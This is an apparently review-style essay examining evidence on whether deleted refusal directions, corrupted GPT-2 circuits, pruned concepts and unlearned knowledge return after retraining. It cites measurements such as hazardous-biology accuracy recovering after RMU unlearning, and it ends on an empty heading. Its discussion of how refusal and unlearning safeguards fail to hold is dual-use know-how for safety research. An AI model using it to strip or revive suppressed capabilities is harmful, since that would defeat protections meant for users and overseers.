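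Small updates can still change behaviour greatly. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far different training stages moved the weights of publicly released models. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15% of their total size in the Olmo-3 models, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, typically moved them by 0.1% or less. For their size, the preference updates changed the models' predictions hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much as random updates did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes weights much less than supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain why RLHF left both edits nearly intact.

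Rounding could have reduced the movement further. Shiromani found that about 90% of a small model's weights stayed frozen during training in the 16-bit format bfloat16 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, without a more precise copy of the weights. Each update to the frozen weights was so small that rounding erased it. Glass and colleagues report training in bfloat16 with learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but don't say whether they kept a more precise copy.

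### How a small component could carry the signal

A restored component of 2% might bring back much of the refusal signal. Refusal depends on how the pattern dᵀW responds to the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, and most of the original pattern may have little to do with that difference.

For example, suppose the original pattern has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the direction that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. A separation of 1 unit between the inputs then produces a signal of 0.05 along d. Suppose the edit removes this pattern and fine-tuning adds a new one of length 0.02, pointing exactly along the separating direction. The new signal is 0.02, so the model has rebuilt 40% of the original signal along d. Yet ρ is only 2%, the cosine between the two patterns is 0.05, and the reversal fraction is 0.1%, which are close to the values in the study.

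On each training example, gradient descent changes dᵀW by a multiple of the layer's input, so training on a few hundred refusals could build a pattern that responds mainly to harmful requests. This doesn't show that it happened in these models, but the weight measurements can't rule it out.

Glass and colleagues also report no significant correlation between recovery in the weights and recovery in behaviour (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.24 to 0.61, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The calculation also pools the refusal and brevity edits, whose ratios are on different scales. Among the refusal runs, supervised fine-tuning had a higher average ρ than RLHF (1.0% compared with 0.5%) and far more behavioural recovery, perhaps only because it changed the models more in every respect.

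### Fact edits that fade without any change to the edited weights

Experiments on edited facts give cleaner evidence that an edit can lose its effect while staying in the weights. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed 1,000 facts in Llama 2 and then fine-tuned different sets of layers on unrelated questions. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

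| Layers fine-tuned | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All | 90.6% |
| Edited layers only | 57.8% |
| Unedited layers only | 60.3% |

In the last row, about 40% of the edits had stopped working even though the edited weights had not changed, so changes elsewhere in the model must have been responsible. The activation measurements help explain how this can happen. Fine-tuning shifted the activations much more than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction, so it could overwhelm the edit's effect without reversing it.

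When an edit stops working, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. In one case, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Refusal is harder to interpret because a refusal rate doesn't distinguish the old way of refusing from a new one.

Wen (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that freezing the layers associated with edited facts helped models keep those facts during fine-tuning. Changes to those layers can therefore contribute to the loss of an edit's effect, though Cheng's results show that such changes are not always necessary.

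### Old routes and new ones

Glass and colleagues suggest that a model might recover by sending the refusal signal through existing circuits or by building new ones, but they didn't trace either route. In SOLAR and Qwen3-14B, the edit only weakened the refusal direction, so fine-tuning could have restored refusal through the original route by strengthening the activations that feed into what was left. Those two models recovered the most, with preservation of −0.04 and 0.15, compared with 0.38 to 0.56 in the fully edited Llama models. Two models are too few to separate the effect of the edit from other differences between the model families.

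A model that no longer refuses may still recognize harmful requests, in which case recovery only has to reconnect recognition to refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight models, then applied the same probes after further fine-tuning. The probes worked as well as before at the request, but at the last token before the answer they lost about half of their separation in the runs that weakened refusal. These models lost refusal through fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to models that lost it through a deleted direction.

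Some evidence also suggests that refusal training reuses components the model already has. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examined models that first learned copying tasks and then learned to refuse some of them. Swapping activations between inputs showed that refusal depended on the components that had been most important for the original tasks.

A model can also learn new ways to refuse, at least when training forces it to. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeatedly identified a direction that a model needed for refusal, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. The finished models had several refusal directions that worked independently. This training used 5,000 harmful prompts and made the old directions unusable at every layer. Glass's fine-tuning had only about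 260 refusals and let the model use d again, so it put much less pressure on the model to find a new direction.

Even without such pressure, models trained to refuse by different methods can end up with different mechanisms for refusing. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models to refuse using three methods, and the resulting refusal directions differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after supervised fine-tuning and an MLP after training on written reasoning about safety.

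Two experiments would narrow down the possibilities. The first would delete d from the revived models' activations again. Glass and colleagues predict that this would no longer stop the models refusing, but they didn't test it or report any other measurement of activations after fine-tuning. If refusal collapsed a second time, the small restored component along d would be the likely cause of its return. The second would repeat the fine-tuning on the fully edited Llama models with every matrix that writes to the residual stream frozen. Nothing could then write along d, so any refusal that returned would have to arise without it.

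## A corrupted circuit that re-forms in GPT-2

Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusal came back, but Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did this kind of tracing for two simpler abilities in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, to get a task wrong, then retrained it to get the task right, and identified which heads were responsible for its behavior at each stage. They conclude that the model returns to its original mechanism, and their results support this for the most important heads. But the revived mechanism is stronger than the original, and the same training on the correct task also strengthens the mechanism in a model that was never corrupted.

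### Naming the indirect object

The main task is to finish a sentence like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and not John, the subject, who appears twice. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score (logit) for the indirect object minus its score for the subject. GPT-2 small averages 3.55, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

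In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of this computation. Name mover heads, such as head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), attend from the end of the sentence to Mary and copy the name to the output. S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to John, the subject, which keeps them from copying his name. Negative name mover heads, such as L11H10, lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to reduce confident mistakes. Other heads detect that John occurs twice and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads.

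When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers".

### Path patching and cross-model patching

Path patching measures how much one head directly affects a chosen later part of the model. To test the effect of L9H9 on the output, researchers run the model on the sentence about Mary and John and save the activations. They then run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so nothing marks one name as the answer. Finally, they repeat the first run but replace L9H9's direct contribution to the output with the one from the second run, keeping the other heads at their original values. A large drop in the logit difference means L9H9 contributes directly. Researchers find the S-inhibition heads by targeting the name movers instead of the output, then continue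 searching backwards from there.

In cross-model activation patching, researchers run the same sentence through two models, copy one head's activations from the second model into the first, and see how the first model's answer changes. They can copy the head's whole output or only its attention pattern, which determines how much the head draws on each token. The two can have opposite effects. After one of the corruptions described below, copying L8H11's attention pattern into the original model lowered the logit difference, but copying its output raised it.

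### What the corruption did

Chhabra and colleagues corrupted the model with altered versions of 6,360 training sentences. In the name moving dataset, a random name replaces the final one, so John gives the drink to Stephanie. After three epochs (passes through the data), the model barely preferred the right answer. In one sentence, it rated Mary only 1.35 times as likely as Elizabeth, a name that wasn't in the sentence. The name movers no longer copied the indirect object because the S-inhibition heads now steered them away from both names. In an earlier workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues traced the fault back one more step, to the heads that detect the repeated name. These heads seemed to work as before, but their signal had become too weak to direct the S-inhibition heads to the subject.

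In the subject duplication dataset, John gives the drink to John. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, which makes the subject more than 60,000 times as likely as the indirect object. The name movers now promoted the subject and suppressed the indirect object. The negative name movers now suppressed the subject, so they still opposed the name movers. The S-inhibition heads lost nearly all their influence.

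A score of −11.06 also means the corrupted model could tell the two names apart very well, since it consistently chose the wrong one. It probably kept much of what the task requires, which left less for retraining to rebuild. Jain and colleagues likewise found that models trained to give wrong counts recovered quickly.

A further dataset, which replaced the second mention of the subject with a random name, had no significant effect on the circuit.

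### The revived circuit

Chhabra's team then trained the corrupted models on the correct sentences, for three epochs after the name-moving corruption and five after the subject-duplication corruption. They report that both models recovered their performance. L9H9 again attended to the indirect object and raised that name's score, more strongly than in the original model. The re-formed circuits contained all the original types of head, plus some additional heads with the same functions.

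These circuits on their own produced 95% and 96% of the revived models' logit differences. That is good evidence that the researchers found the circuits these models use, but not that they are the original circuits. The score compares each model only with its own circuit, so a model that had built an entirely new circuit could score just as high.

The evidence about individual heads is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Chhabra and colleagues say their findings extend to other heads, but they plot the revived behaviour only for L9H9. They report cross-model patching for the corrupted models and for models trained only on correct sentences, but not for the revived models. Copying each revived head into the original model would have tested directly whether it performs the same function.

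Corruption also left every head in place, unlike pruning, after which a concept can reappear in other neurons. Some of the old heads may therefore have needed only their usual inputs to resume their roles. The paper doesn't report how far any head's weights moved, so we can't tell whether a head relearned its role or only regained its inputs.

### The same training without corruption

The revived circuit's extra strength is not an effect of relearning. Chhabra's team also trained the original GPT-2 on the correct sentences, and its circuit grew stronger in the same way. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues.

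| Epochs on correct sentences | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Part due to added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.10 | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

After three epochs, the original 26 heads accounted for about 9.3 of the circuit's 11.5, three times their earlier contribution, so most of the gain came from the original heads performing their existing roles more strongly. Some heads also changed roles. L10H10, formerly a backup, became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the negative name movers grew stronger.

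The further-trained original is therefore the right control here too. Chhabra and colleagues had such a model but used it to study how training strengthens a circuit, and they compared the revived models with the untouched GPT-2. For the indirect-object task, readers can't compare the revived models with the further-trained original because the paper doesn't report the revived models' logit differences. After three epochs, a revived model with a logit difference of 11.5 would have fully matched the further-trained original, while one at 5 would have exceeded the untouched GPT-2 but remained far below the further-trained model.

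### A closer comparison on the second task

The greater-than task comes closer to the right comparison. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is above 32. The probability difference is the total probability of years above 32 minus that of the other years. They found seven attention heads that carry the start year to the last four MLP layers, which then raise the probability of later years.

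Chhabra and colleagues corrupted this ability by training GPT-2 on sentences about wars that ended before they began. After three epochs, the probability difference was −97%. MLP 9 now favoured earlier years, and L9H1, the head that normally supplies it with the start year, had dropped out of the circuit. Training on correct sentences for three epochs reversed both changes.

They found these circuits with EAP-IG, an automatic method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. Their diagrams label every head, so readers can count the heads that the circuits share.

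| Model | Probability difference | Circuit alone | Heads in circuit | Of Hanna's seven heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Hanna and colleagues) | 81.7% | 72.7% | 7 | 7 |
| Original, then correct sentences | 95% | 84% | 15 | 7 |
| Corrupted | −97% | not reported | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted, then correct sentences | 94% | 88% | 17 | 7 |

The 88% is ambiguous because the paper describes it as a share "of the total probability difference". If it is a share, the revived circuit reaches about 83% on its own, and the uncorrupted model's 84% is also 88% of its total. Either way, the revived model performs almost exactly like the uncorrupted model with the same training. The head count in the first row can't be compared with the others because Hanna and colleagues searched by hand and left the early layers out of their main circuit.

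The revived and uncorrupted circuits share 11 heads, where random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Much of that overlap survived corruption, since the corrupted circuit shared eight heads with the uncorrupted one. Retraining restored four more and removed one of the eight. The restored heads include L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1, the three of Hanna's seven heads that corruption had removed. L7H2, L8H1 and L10H7 appear in the corrupted circuit but not in Hanna's or the uncorrupted one, although the paper says that corruption added no new heads. All three were gone after retraining.

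### How much overlap counts as a return

Ten heads appear in only the revived circuit or only the uncorrupted one. Seven of these are in the first two layers, where *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) finds that fine-tuning changes circuits least, so some of the mismatch may be noise from the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows how large such noise can be. Circuits found from different groups of inputs overlapped about as much as circuits found from repeated samples of the same group, and they were largely interchangeable in use. Chhabra's diagrams don't include repeated runs, so we can't tell how many of the ten heads would differ between two uncorrupted models.

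High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for unrelated tasks in Gemma-2 models, and found that the circuits shared 62% to 100% of their combined components. The revived and uncorrupted greater-than circuits share 52% of their combined heads. Overlap is therefore weaker evidence that the circuit returned than the behaviour of L9H1 and MLP 9, which did the same things after retraining as before corruption.

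Even uninterrupted training can replace the heads in a circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, through the training of three models with about a billion weights. The models gained this ability early and kept it, but the heads that first provided it overlapped with the final ones by only about a third. So if Chhabra's revived models had used different heads, that alone wouldn't have proved lasting damage.

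Chhabra's comparison covers only whole heads and MLP layers, so it could miss changes inside them. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The neurons remained concentrated in the same layers, but only 8% to 29% of them were the same.

Backup heads are also easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to pick out the eight known backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Disabling heads one at a time scored only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that looked for changes after the main name movers were removed scored 0.94. Chhabra and colleagues did disable the name movers when searching for backups. The workshop version of their paper reports that the backup name movers also recovered after retraining, but it plots the revived behaviour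 of only one head, L9H9.

On balance, the claim that the original circuit re-forms holds up well for the main parts of the greater-than circuit and is plausible for the indirect-object circuit. The evidence comes from one small model, two tasks built from sentence templates, and retraining on the same task that was corrupted. Chhabra and colleagues say that more work is needed on other architectures and tasks.

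### Newer circuit comparisons

Later studies supply some of the missing controls, but they don't follow a language model's circuit through the original, suppressed and revived checkpoints. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) prunes models and then trains them to repair the damage. As a control, it runs the same training without pruning. In GPT-2, this control barely changed how widely the indirect-object circuit was spread across connections (50.7 before and 50.5 after). Further training therefore doesn't always widen a circuit, and each retraining procedure needs its own control. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) applies cross-model patching to every head of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Retraining those models on the lost abilities and repeating the patching would give the comparison that Chhabra's study lacks.

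There is also direct evidence that a circuit can keep working while training suppresses the behaviour it produces. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined models trained to ignore misleading cues in their prompts. When the trained models still followed a cue, patching the original circuit's heads corrected 60% to 91% of the errors. For two of the training methods, most of the improvement came from the layers before the circuit, which may have sent it less of the cue. Such a model might regain the behaviour without any repair to the circuit.

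*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) does include revived models, in networks small enough that each logical rule can be read from the weights. After a rule was erased, fine-tuning on unrelated rules moved the weights that had encoded it almost exactly along the line back to their original values. This is closer to a literal return than anything measured in GPT-2, although the result describes only the direction the weights moved, not how far.

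Whether the old mechanism returns may depend on how long the suppression lasts. Chhabra and colleagues wrote in their workshop paper that models retrieve their original mechanisms "no matter the extent of corruption", but the published version omits that phrase. The retraining results they describe in detail follow only three to five epochs of corruption. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks trained on an artificial grammar first lost some of its rules quickly and then drifted slowly. Between the two stages, they could relearn most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but they lost that advantage after the slow drift.

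## A pruned concept that reappears in other neurons

The circuit that Chhabra and colleagues corrupted kept all its heads and re-formed largely in the same ones. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, instead zeroed the half of each model's neurons most closely tied to place names, retrained the models, and looked for the concept in the remaining neurons. The models recovered, and some surviving neurons took on place names. The paper concludes that the concept moves to earlier layers, into neurons that already held similar concepts, but most of the apparent move to earlier layers is a side effect of the pruning.

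### The experiment and its two measures

Lo and colleagues trained three pretrained language models to mark the names of people, places and organizations in a text, a task called named entity recognition. They trained each model for three epochs on about 15,000 sentences of news. Two of the models were DistilBERT, with 66 million weights, and DistilGPT2, with 82 million. They describe the third as the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. That model has 48 layers, but their results cover 12, which matches the smallest GPT-2.

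To find the neurons tied to place names, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average activation on other words from its average on place names. They ranked the neurons by this difference and split the ranking into groups of 100. A neuron's concept saliency is the position of its group, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1 and the lowest score close to 0. The researchers then set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs.

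Concept similarity compares what a neuron responded to in the original model with what it responds to after retraining. For each model, Lo and colleagues took the five tokens that accounted for most of the variation in the neuron's activation. They converted these tokens to vectors with Word2Vec, which gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways, and averaged them. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages and treated a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

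### How well the models recovered

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the names and rarely marks anything else. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the second column, which comes from one run. The last column is a baseline in which Lo and colleagues pruned half of the neurons at random.

| Stage | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, place names | DistilGPT2, all names | DistilGPT2, random pruning |
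|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Pruned | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance within two epochs of retraining. But pruning half of its neurons had left it unable to do the task at all. The score for all names fell as far as the score for places, so the pruning had not removed place names in particular.

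The recovery was also slower than "two epochs" may suggest. With 8 sentences per step, two epochs is about 3,700 training steps, during which the model saw about 14,000 place names. The original model learned the whole task in three epochs. A useful control would be to zero the same neurons in the pretrained DistilBERT, before it learned the task, and then train it in the same way. Without that control, it is unclear how much knowledge of the task survived pruning and how much the model relearned from its general knowledge of English.

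DistilGPT2 finished well above its original score, probably because three epochs had not been enough to train it fully. Here too, there is no comparison with the original model after further training.

### The random baseline

Pruning random neurons cut DistilGPT2's score by half, while pruning the neurons most tied to place names cut it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues say this is expected because random neurons "likely do not capture coherent concepts" needed for the task, but if so, removing them should do less damage. More likely, DistilGPT2 didn't depend much on the neurons the ranking picked out. If that's right, its quick recovery is poor evidence of relearning, because it had little to relearn.

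Other ways of choosing neurons give the opposite result. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, chosen because they work together in networks, hurt performance far more than disabling 15% at random. Lo and colleagues report no random baseline for DistilBERT, the model that concept pruning harmed most, so some or all of that harm may have come from losing half of the neurons, regardless of which ones.

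They also take the faster recovery after concept pruning as a sign that it triggers a distinct kind of adaptation, but the randomly pruned model just had more performance to regain. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B reached the same performance on Python code after moderate recovery training, whether pruning had removed random neurons or those that seemed least important.

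### Where the concept went

Lo and colleagues counted the neurons with a saliency above 0.5 in each layer. In DistilBERT, the last layer held 22.08% of these salient neurons before pruning and 8.98% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.51% to 20.11%. This is their main evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers.

Pruning explains most of the fall in the last layer's share of salient neurons. DistilBERT has 768 neurons in each of its six layers and another 768 in the embedding layer (layer 0), which turns tokens into vectors. Pruning the top half removes 2,688 of these 5,376 neurons. About 594 of the removed neurons (22.08%) are in the last layer, which leaves about 174 there, or 6.5% of the remaining neurons. If the retrained model's salient neurons were scattered at random among the remaining neurons, the last layer's share would have fallen to 6.5%, further than it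 did. The last column repeats this calculation for every layer.

| Layer | Share of salient neurons, original | Share after retraining | Share if scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.28% | 8.98% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 11.36% | 13.47% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 10.35% | 16.25% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 11.41% | 16.25% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 13.51% | 20.11% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 19.01% | 15.98% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 22.08% | 8.98% | 6.5% |

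After retraining, layers 4, 5 and 6 had more salient neurons than random scattering would produce, and layers 0 to 3 had fewer. The concept stayed concentrated in the second half of the model, with a smaller shift towards the middle. The share of available neurons that were salient rose from 47% to 67% in layer 4 and fell from 77% to 69% in the last layer.

Even that shift may come from pruning alone. Saliency ranks neurons within one model, so once pruning removes the top half, the highest-ranked remaining neurons move to the top of the list even if they haven't changed. Repeating the count after pruning but before retraining would separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining.

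The tokens that individual neurons respond to are better evidence of relearning, because they don't depend on a ranking. After two epochs, one of the most salient neurons had switched from surnames such as Wilcox and Peterson to place names such as Congo and Delhi. Another had switched from numbers and assorted words to parts of place names, including "Aires" and "Lumpur". Judging by their index numbers, four of the five most salient neurons that Lo and colleagues list were in the last layer, and the fifth was in the one before.

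### The GPT-2 models

In GPT-2, the salient neurons were more evenly spread across layers after retraining. Before pruning, the share per layer rose from 5.6% in layer 1 to 11.4% in layer 11, but layer 12 held only 0.8%. After retraining, each layer held between 6.0% and 11.2%, with the most in layer 12. Here too, the pruning explains much of the change, since it removed most of layer 11 and hardly touched layer 12. Because the last layer gained the most, the change is hard to describe as a move to earlier layers.

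The published "before" and "after" columns for DistilGPT2 are almost certainly swapped. As printed, they show the last layer's share falling from 25.8% to 7.8%, which seems to fit the claim better. But every percentage in the "before" column corresponds to a whole number of neurons out of 1,300, and every percentage in the "after" column to a whole number out of 2,700. A model that has lost half of its neurons should have the smaller total, as it does in the results for GPT-2 and for random pruning. The "after" column also closely matches the unpruned DistilGPT2 from the random-pruning experiment, whose last layer held 7.0%.

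With the columns exchanged, the last layer's share rises from 7.8% to 25.8%, compared with a rise from 7.0% to 28.3% after random pruning. Lo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of pruning redistribute the concept differently, but in this reading they have a similar effect, as both increase the last layer's share.

### Whether the pruned neurons could return

If the pruned neurons stayed at zero throughout retraining, the recovered ability had to be somewhere else. Lo and colleagues multiply the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, but they don't say whether they applied it again during retraining, and their other descriptions conflict. They write in the abstract of tracking the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", and their pseudocode calculates similarity only for neurons in the pruned set. But they calculate the shares over unpruned neurons only, and in a caption they describe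 the pruned neurons as inactive on all real tokens.

The pruned neurons could have stayed at zero even without a mask. Suppose a neuron contributes a σ(w·x) to the next layer, where σ(0) = 0. The gradient for the outgoing weights a is proportional to the neuron's activation, and the gradient for the incoming weights w is proportional to a. If pruning sets both to zero, both gradients are zero and the neuron stays at zero throughout training. If pruning zeroes only the incoming weights, the neuron can recover. Lo and colleagues don't specify which weights they zeroed. The pruned neurons probably stayed at zero. If so, the weights cannot have returned to θ0, and the model could recover the concept only by relocating it to other neurons.

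*Superweight Surgery*, a blog post, describes a small experiment on OLMo-1B in which setting a single weight to zero made the model produce incoherent text. The author then trained an adjustment to the matrix row containing that weight, using the original model's outputs as the target. After 400 steps, the adjustment had removed 92.7% of the increase in loss. Training could have restored the one missing weight, but it spread the repair across many weights in the row, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse. This is one run on one model, but it suggests that relocation can happen even when the original weight could be restored.

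An experiment can also rule out a return to the original weights by freezing the damaged ones. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) does this with six image generators that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh, including one pruned with ConceptPrune. It trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. After 100 steps, the style was missing from at most 18.5% of the images from each of five models, but from 72.5% of the images from the sixth. An added matrix can cancel an edit to the attention weights it modifies, so recovery with frozen weights does not always prove that the style has moved to a new location. The paper also did not include, for comparison, a generator that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work, so some of the style may be newly learned.

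### Neurons that already held something similar

A model that relearns a concept in other neurons may not have learned it from scratch. Lo and colleagues propose that some surviving neurons were "primed" because they already responded to related words. In DistilBERT, the neurons with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity.

Lo and colleagues' main example is neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT. The five tokens it originally responded to most were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the top five included "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had taken on words connected with places while keeping two of its old ones. Most of the final tokens are adjectives of nationality or region, not place names, and "Egyptian" was among the original five, so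 the neuron may have extended an existing association more than it acquired a new one. Lo and colleagues infer that neurons can hold a blend of old and new concepts. They first wrote that their findings "demonstrate" this, but in the version published in August 2024 they say only that the findings suggest it.

The researchers are also cautious about the link between similarity and saliency. Most neurons score above 0.5 on both, but with a wide spread, and in DistilGPT2 similarity was high whatever the saliency. Their experiment on person names gives further reason for doubt. After eight epochs, average similarity was 0.925 in layer 0 but only 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6, the two layers where the neurons were most salient. There may still be a link within each layer, but the neurons in layers 5 and 6 had almost completely changed what they responded to.

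A high similarity score may also mean that a neuron has hardly changed. A neuron that already responded weakly to place names would rise in the ranking once the stronger ones were pruned, and it would score high on both measures without relearning anything. A stronger test of priming would be to prune the related neurons as well and check whether relearning slows down.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, ran a similar test on larger models. They erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier methods edit the MLP layers and leave traces of the concept in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. Suslik and colleagues removed those traces too, changing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. After Llama relearned from a few paragraphs about the concept,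 its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 35% with their full method and 70% to 76% with earlier methods. Guessing gives 25%. Their full method also edits the MLP layers differently, but adding the embedding step to two existing methods also reduced accuracy after relearning. Traces left elsewhere in a model therefore do seem to help a concept return.

Relearning is much slower when the rest of the model holds little of the concept. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights so that text labelled as biology could update only a small, designated set of heads and neurons, which they then zeroed. The model needed 350 steps of further training to match the biology loss of an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and related sciences. A model suppressed with RMU needed 50. Zeroing parts of a network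 can thus have nearly the same effect as never training it on the subject, but here the training had already confined the knowledge to those parts. Lo and colleagues pruned ordinary models, whose training had not confined concepts in this way.

### Tests in larger models

The study by Lo and colleagues is early work on small models, and later experiments on larger models test only parts of its account. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) physically removed MLP neurons from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so relearning could not reuse the same neurons. After about 35% of the neurons were removed, fine-tuning restored between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy in mathematics and programming. The accuracy of the 7-billion-weight mathematics model, for example, fell from 94.5% to 57.9% and recovered to 73.8%.

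However, these were the neurons least specific to the task. Removing about 10% of the most specific ones reduced accuracy to zero. Retraining those models would have been the closer parallel, but Siam and colleagues don't report doing so. They also didn't track which of the remaining neurons took over.

Whole neurons may be the wrong unit for tracking a concept. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out that a concept can be spread over many neurons, each of which can take part in many other concepts. Their method removes only the part of each neuron's output that points in a direction associated with the concept. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, concepts erased this way were harder to relearn than those erased by the methods they compared it with. If concepts are spread out like this, pruning the neurons most tied to place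 names would leave fragments of the concept in other neurons, and retraining could strengthen those fragments in place.

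## What a return, or its absence, would show

The models that Lo and colleagues pruned relearned place names, probably without regaining the pruned neurons. People who run such experiments usually want to know more, such as whether suppression erased anything or whether tools built for the original model still work. Three tempting inferences about such questions can be wrong.

### "It returned, so it was never erased"

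This inference assumes that relearning could not have taught the model the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a language model that had never seen the facts in TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, because it is older than the collection. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. They attribute the gain to accidental regularities in the questions. If an unlearned model had made the same gain, it would have seemed to remember the facts.

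The inference is safer when the relearning data are too few to teach much. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set, too few to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, raised it to 62.4%.

When a model relearns from more data, the speed of relearning is better evidence than the return itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fine-tunes models on medical text until they match an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model pretrained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model suppressed with RMU, and a model pretrained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The estimate of how much knowledge survived RMU therefore depends heavily on which of the two filtered models is used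 as the control.

Final scores may not show whether a model revived old knowledge or learned it for the first time. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares an unfiltered model of 3 billion weights with a filtered one and a "recovered" one, which later trained on the withheld data. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements on viral proteins. The filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one, while the recovered model scored 0.025 above it, a difference well within chance. After 3,000 steps of identical fine-tuning, the recovered and unfiltered models were within 0.001 of each other. By this score, the recovered model looks like one that has fully returned to an earlier state, even though it had no earlier learning from the withheld data to revive.

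The same problem could affect representations. Suppose a relearned model's activations have a similarity of 0.95 to the original's. If a model from the same pretraining, taught the material for the first time, reaches 0.94, the high score reflects the shared pretraining and training on the same material. If it reaches only 0.70, something specific to the original probably survived. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) includes a model that could be taught the material for this comparison, an image classifier retrained from the same pretrained checkpoint on the retain set alone. The paper's own tests restore internal features directly, without relearning. In models unlearned with methods such as SCRUB, restoring features in deeper layers brought accuracy almost back to the original level.

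### "It did not return, so it was erased"

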